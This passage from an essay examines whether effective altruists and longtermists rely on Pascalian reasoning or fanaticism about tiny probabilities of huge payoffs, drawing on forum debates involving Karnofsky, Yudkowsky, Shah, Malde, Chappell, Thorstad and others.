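In 2013 Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether many people accepted Pascalian arguments for giving to charity. They were commenting on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, under a post that defended existential risk charities against a statistical argument by Karnofsky. Karnofsky thought he and the post's author agreed that the possibility of a vast payoff neither rules a charity out nor shows that it is a good one. But he believed many readers disagreed, and that an argument like Pascal's mugging was enough to convince them a donation was outstanding.

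Yudkowsky replied, "Who?" He was fairly sure that a large majority of the forum's readers would refuse to pay the mugger. Another participant suggested testing this by offering people an unimaginably large reward, delivered through godlike powers, in exchange for everything in their bank accounts, and seeing who accepted.

That test is too narrow. Karnofsky's example compared a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives with a 50% chance of saving one. Someone could find the first option compelling and still laugh at a stranger who claimed to be a god. A critic offered a more realistic example, the claim that each dollar donated would save eight lives. The argument that followed in *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* shifted to the recorded talk with the 7% estimate, so it didn't produce a clear case of what Karnofsky had described.

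Such people do exist, though, so the group contains both views. Brennan, who defends taking AI risk seriously, writes in *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager* that "some very silly people" have used Pascalian reasoning about the long-term future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that, if fanaticism is true, any chance of creating infinite value in the far future outweighs everything else.

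There is much less evidence that anyone hides one of them. The person who told Wiblin about hearing Pascalian arguments face to face didn't say whether the same speakers argued differently in public. A reader of the philosopher Richard Chappell's post *X-risk agnosticism* suggested a possible motive for adjusting the public message: people tend either to exaggerate or to ignore risks between 0.1% and 5%, so advocates who want to be taken seriously have an incentive to raise their estimates slightly. The reader thought this could count as manipulation or as a helpful nudge. But a motive isn't evidence that anyone did it, and exaggerating a 2% risk is different from concealing a reliance on tiny probabilities. Some people are also open about that reliance. On a public podcast, Cotra compared longtermist giving to a lottery ticket.

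### Fanatical up to a point

In 2022, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum debated the movement's actual reasons under Thornley's *Paper summary* (2022), the forum version of the digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the paper's suggestion that perhaps we should accept fanaticism. He argued that a fanatic should do whatever most increases the chance of infinite value. That might mean looking for a way to keep the universe habitable forever, or for unknown laws of physics that would let computers run infinitely many happy simulations. Longtermists don't choose their projects this way, so Shah concluded that they don't accept fanaticism and shouldn't use "fanaticism is fine" to persuade anyone else.

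Jack Malde, another forum user, answered that reducing existential risk is probably the best way to increase the chance of infinite value, since humanity has to survive to look for it. Shah agreed that a fanatic might do the same work, but said his claim was about why people do it. Malde wasn't sure what their motive was.

Malde thought that effective altruists are, in practice, "quite fanatical, but only to a certain point". They probably wouldn't pay Pascal's mugger, but many would rather give to a fund for the long-term future than to GiveWell's charities, even though each donor has very little chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shah replied that trying to stop everyone from dying isn't fanatical when there is a specific way everyone could die that doesn't seem all that unlikely. By Malde's standard, he argued, many ordinary acts would be fanatical. For example, buying less chicken helps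 chickens only if it causes the shop to order one fewer shipment and the farm to raise fewer birds as a result. Similarly, a $25 donation is very unlikely to cause an extra distribution of bed nets.

Malde thought the odds in these examples were probably much better than the odds of averting a catastrophe. Shah disagreed about at least one other example, voting. He thought he was more likely to avert an existential catastrophe than to decide the next US presidential election with his vote.

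Malde then proposed comparing whole lifetimes. He argued that someone who gives regularly to GiveWell's charities for decades can be more than 50% confident of saving lives, but someone who spends decades on existential risk can't be nearly so confident of preventing a catastrophe. Shah asked why Malde would add up one person's donations over time but not the careers of many people. Shah thought his future self differed from other people only in being more similar to his present self, so he found it arbitrary to count only one person's efforts together.

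Malde's comparison seems fair on any view of personal identity. Shah's examples show that people routinely act on tiny chances, but most of those acts belong to habits that will probably do some good over a lifetime. A career in AI safety may well be worthwhile, but it will probably make no difference to whether humanity survives. Whether that makes it fanatical depends on whether one uses individual or collective odds, as in Kosonen's asteroid case.

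Neither Shah nor Malde clearly contradicts himself. Shah rejects fanaticism and asks others not to argue from it. Malde finds the arguments for acting fanatically very strong and Pascal's mugging "a bit ridiculous", but is open to the idea that one should hand over the money. Greaves and MacAskill suggest both that fanaticism may be acceptable and that their argument may not need it, which is consistent because they offer these as separate replies. Shah's criticism applies best to somebody who uses fanaticism to persuade doubters but would never let it decide their own work.

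Shah also said he knew of nobody working to reduce the risk who thought that $1 billion would cut it by only 1 in 100,000, the lower bound that Greaves and MacAskill use. The only possible exceptions he could think of were Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, "but probably not even them". If Yudkowsky did hold that view, he couldn't defend the effort by saying that it had good odds as a whole, because at that rate even $10 billion would buy only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

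The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is a better candidate for holding both views, claiming to be a "card-carrying fanatic" in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025) and denying in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* that people can dismiss AI risk as Pascalian. But the second post argues that tiny probabilities do count, and adds that even someone who ignores them should not ignore a risk above about 1 in 10,000. Bentham's Bulldog would turn down both Pascal's wager and the mugger because there are probably better ways to pursue infinite value, which is a reason a fanatic can consistently give.

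One reader suspected that fanatics still ignore their theory when it becomes too unpleasant. The reader argued that if there is a slim chance that everyone who dies goes to heaven, expected value favors human extinction, but fanatics don't recommend it. A fanatic could reply that survival offers a better chance of infinite value, or that extinction might lead to something infinitely bad. To support either reply, the fanatic would need to compare the probabilities, and refusing to do so would be better evidence of inconsistency than refusing to pay Pascal's mugger.

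### A 1% chance without new evidence

The fourth charge, that advocates would carry on however their probabilities changed, depends partly on where the probabilities come from. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell, 2025) argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model on which preventing extinction this century would save 10 billion lives, and gives 1% to a model on which it would save 100 quadrillion. The expected number is about 1 quadrillion lives, and almost all of it comes from the second model. Critics therefore can't show that the expected stakes are low just by showing that they are low on the most plausible model.

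Chappell's main example was Thorstad, who had concluded that the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that today's high risk will later fall sharply, is probably false. Chappell argued that this conclusion isn't enough, because even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would make the expected stakes enormous.

Thorstad replied in December 2025 that longtermists often answer doubts about a strong claim by giving it a "nontrivial probability" such as 1%, without offering substantial new evidence for it. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the largest values combine the claims that existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%,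 or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

Thorstad compared it with a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, and most of them must be extremely improbable because they can't all be true. He therefore thinks that a strong claim about the far future should start with a tiny probability, and that anyone who wants to assign it a higher one must argue for doing so.

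Thorstad also warned that longtermists can't keep using this reply indefinitely. They may need it for the time of perils, then for the size of the future population, and again for disputed questions about ethics and decision theory. If eight independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below even Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Someone who sincerely rejects Pascalian reasoning could therefore end up relying on it without assigning any one claim a probability below 1%.

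Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread the post. He said the 1% was there to illustrate how to calculate expected value when several models might be right, and that he hadn't tried to persuade anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. People start with different views about what is plausible, and Chappell thought it unfair for Thorstad to treat his own views as the default and demand extensive argument only from the other side. In Chappell's view, anyone who wants to change another person's mind, optimist or pessimist, needs to offer a reason.

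Chappell does give reasons in *X-risk agnosticism*, namely that humanity might spread so widely among the stars that no single disaster could reach everyone, or that safe AI might become much better than today's police at finding and stopping threats. He considers neither outrageously unlikely. Someone else in the discussion of Thorstad's post pointed out that people generally want to avoid disasters and will work to prevent them, whereas hardly anyone wants a future of compulsory carols. That is a good reason to give the time of perils a much higher probability than the time of carols, though it doesn't show how much higher.

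Thorstad replied that his academic readers already understood how uncertainty affects expected value. He hadn't stated a probability for the hypothesis because he didn't think his paper had given enough grounds for one.

Chappell is right that a claim that is probably false can still matter a great deal in an expected value calculation, but this doesn't settle what probability to assign it. His rule about the burden of proof also seems reasonable. Under it, the burden often falls on the advocates, because they are usually the ones asking other people to donate, change careers or pass laws. Someone who is only explaining their own priorities doesn't have the same burden.

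A reader of Chappell's post objected that anyone who gives a long future a substantial probability could also be accused of overconfidence, since they must believe that the risk of extinction in some distant century is minuscule. The reader later withdrew this objection, because the risk doesn't have to fall very fast. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second for those who reach it, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving the first century is 1/2, the first two 1/3, and the first three 1/4. Humanity's expected lifespan in centuries is then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

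The calculation is correct, but it won't reassure a moderate. The first thousand centuries add only about 6.5 centuries to the expected lifespan. The total reaches 20 only if we count futures of more than 700 million centuries, and the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 700 million. The infinite total comes from ever longer futures with ever smaller probabilities. The reader who withdrew the objection still had reservations about basing decisions on small chances of high stakes.

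Chappell dismisses Pascal's muggers by giving their claims a vanishingly low probability. In the discussion with Thorstad's readers, he said this meant treating the astronomical stakes themselves as a sign that the probability is proportionately negligible. One reader wanted to treat the vast future the same way. Chappell replied that the stakes of existential risk seemed much more credible to him, and that he had little to add for someone who didn't share that judgment. His position is consistent, but it depends on judging the two cases to be different.

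In *X-risk agnosticism*, he puts the chance of a global existential catastrophe this century between 0.1% and 5%, with 1% as his own guess, and admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". He could easily imagine an argument that lowered his figure to 0.1%, but not one that convinced him there was nothing to worry about. A 0.1% chance of everyone dying is still a substantial risk, so this isn't Pascalian reasoning. He suggests that society could stop spending money on the problem if it could confidently put the risk below perhaps 1 in a million, and he rejects devoting 99.9% of the world's resources to it.

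However, his method makes it difficult to reach an estimate as low as 1 in a million. If he gives 1% weight to a pessimistic model that puts the risk at 10%, his overall estimate can't fall below 0.1%, no matter how low the other models put it. Evidence would have to nearly eliminate the pessimistic model before he could stop worrying. The fourth charge therefore has some force even against people who never use tiny probabilities.

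MIRI said it would give AI alignment a lower priority if the risks turned out to be very unlikely, while Lewis would continue even if they were as unlikely as an asteroid impact. Lewis isn't contradicting himself, since he never said that such odds were too low to act on. But both are predicting their own behavior, and a record of what people did after lowering their estimates would be better evidence.

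### Four choices

The principles conflict less often than the debate about them suggests. In the table below, the refuser takes Yudkowsky's position, the fanatic maximises expected value with no upper limit, and the moderate may set the cutoff for small probabilities almost anywhere.

| Choice | Refuser | Fanatic | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 1 million chance of averting the same catastrophe, at the same cost | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
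| A 1 in 1 million chance of saving a vast future, or 1,000 lives for certain | Save the 1,000 | Take the chance | Depends on the limit |
| Whether to take a small share in a joint project with a 7% chance of averting a catastrophe | Join | Join if nothing else has higher expected value | Join if the limit applies to the whole project |
| Whether to pay Pascal's mugger | No | Probably not, but the reason is disputed | No |

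Everyone prefers the better odds in the first choice, as expected value also recommends. The only exception would be a moderate whose threshold was above 1 in 1,000, who would be indifferent between the two.

In the second choice, no one can look for better odds, so the principles give different answers. If the vast future contains 100 quadrillion lives, the gamble is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, and the fanatic takes it. Yudkowsky's standard for long-term projects implies that he should save the 1,000 people. Among moderates, Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would exclude the gamble, Monton's would allow it, and Tarsney's theory makes it a borderline case if uncertainty about the world's total value spans a billion lives.

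The sure option may also be worth more than it appears. Karnofsky suspected in the 2013 discussion that people who make Pascalian arguments neglect the further effects of ordinary good deeds. Saving someone's life can lead them to help others, and may eventually have a tiny chance of an enormous impact. A fanatic who counts remote chances in favor of the long shot has to count them in favor of the sure option too. This narrows the gap between the two by an unknown amount, but it doesn't support the refuser's principle, because the fanatic is still multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, now for both options.

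AI safety work, as its advocates usually describe it, most resembles the third choice. Someone who rejects Pascalian reasoning can justify joining only by judging the effort as a whole, as Yudkowsky does and as Lewis allows in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A fanatic doesn't need that justification, but might find an odder project with a higher expected value.

The mugger is a harder test for the fanatic than for the others. Wilkinson hoped for a better rule about dealing with other agents, but a participant in the 2013 discussion gave a simpler reason to refuse. The mugger claims that enormous payoffs are possible and that paying is more likely to produce them than anything else the victim could do with the money. Ordinary evidence may not make the first claim improbable enough to ignore, but it is easily enough to reject the second. Another participant added that someone who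 pays the first mugger will have no money left for a second one who proves their powers by making glowing letters appear in the air.

This does let a fanatic keep their wallet, but they should then spend the money on a better long shot. Someone who rejects fanaticism would be happy to spend it on bed nets.

One of Lewis's readers would reject the mugger without using a probability threshold, by ignoring any argument that supports the opposite action equally well. By this test, AI safety work would be Pascalian if advanced AI were so remote that today's research was as likely to increase the danger as to reduce it, which is how the reader said some people see it. Their objection doesn't depend on the size of the probability.

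### Ways to reconcile the two positions

The simplest reconciliation is that fanaticism is sufficient for longtermism but not necessary, because people who reject it can still support the same work if the odds are good enough. One forum user pointed out that existential risk is so neglected that a career spent on it should reduce the risk by far more than the tiny amount a fanatic would accept.

This reconciliation works only when the odds are that good. Tarsney has argued elsewhere that, on some plausible views of the world, longtermist projects beat the alternatives largely because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If so, the case for longtermism needs either factual claims that are plausible but not obvious, or a tolerance for fanaticism. An advocate who rejects fanaticism has to defend those factual claims, and can't consistently appeal to the size of the future instead whenever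 someone challenges them.

A commenter in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* proposed instead that fanaticism is fine in principle but never matters in practice. On this view, whenever someone offers a payoff of V, the probability of getting it is below 1/V, so its expected value is less than one. Another commenter replied that nobody can simply declare this, and that choosing probabilities to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is motivated reasoning. Wilkinson also rejected the proposal, because he thinks Dyson's Wager is a mostly realistic choice.

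A more promising way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish a theory of which option is best from a rule for fallible people to follow. Yudkowsky writes in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* that he rejects Pascal's wager on "sheerly practical grounds". Wilkinson's paper is about which of two gambles is better when the probabilities are given. A gamble could be better by that standard, but people who went looking for gambles like it could still do worse because they would get the probabilities wrong.

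One of Lewis's readers gave an example from school debating. A speaker claims that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. An opponent takes one minute to argue this down to 0.1% and another to argue it down to 0.01%, then runs out of time with five similarly good arguments left. The speaker replies that even a 0.01% chance of such an enormous disaster is worth worrying about. But if each remaining argument would cut the figure by another factor of ten, it would end up at 1 in a billion, and a sensible listener should allow for that now. Another reader was trying to estimate how much a year of AI safety research would reduce the risk. With five inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

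These are good reasons for a practical rule against long shots. They don't apply to a tiny probability that has been reliably measured, so someone who rejects Pascalian reasoning only on practical grounds may have to accept a well-measured long shot. The philosophers also don't all limit themselves to which option is best. Wilkinson asks in his paper's abstract which option is better, but in his forum post he defines fanaticism as the view that we are "rationally required to choose" the risky one.

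Greaves and MacAskill also connect the two questions. As Thornley summarises their argument, if some acts have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from us and violate no serious moral constraint, we should do one of them. They think this applies to the most important decisions people face today. A longtermist who accepts that argument can't treat the value of the far future as a purely theoretical matter. Thorstad points out that the argument requires longtermist projects to be much better than the alternatives, so each hundredfold reduction in their expected value weakens it.

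The last way to reconcile the two positions is to say that different members hold different views, as Yudkowsky and Wilkinson do. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure which of them is right. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such a person should mostly act like a fanatic.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that value has an upper limit. Option A gives you 50,000 units of value if value has a limit. Option B gives you 10 billion units if it has no limit. B seems better, because it offers far more value at the same odds. Option C gives you a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if there is no limit. A fanatic thinks C is better than B, so C is also better than A. Someone only half convinced that value is unlimited would then give up a 50% chance of 50,000 units for a minuscule chance of infinite value.

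One reader objected that value can't be counted like apples. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument requires only that some outcomes on one theory be clearly better than some outcomes on another. But the argument also requires the step from B to C, which a moderate rejects, since someone can believe that value is unlimited and still ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. In a more elaborate version, the long shot produces its value only if maximising expected value is also correct. That theory would then favour the long shot, but a person who doubts the theory needn't base their overall ranking of options on it.
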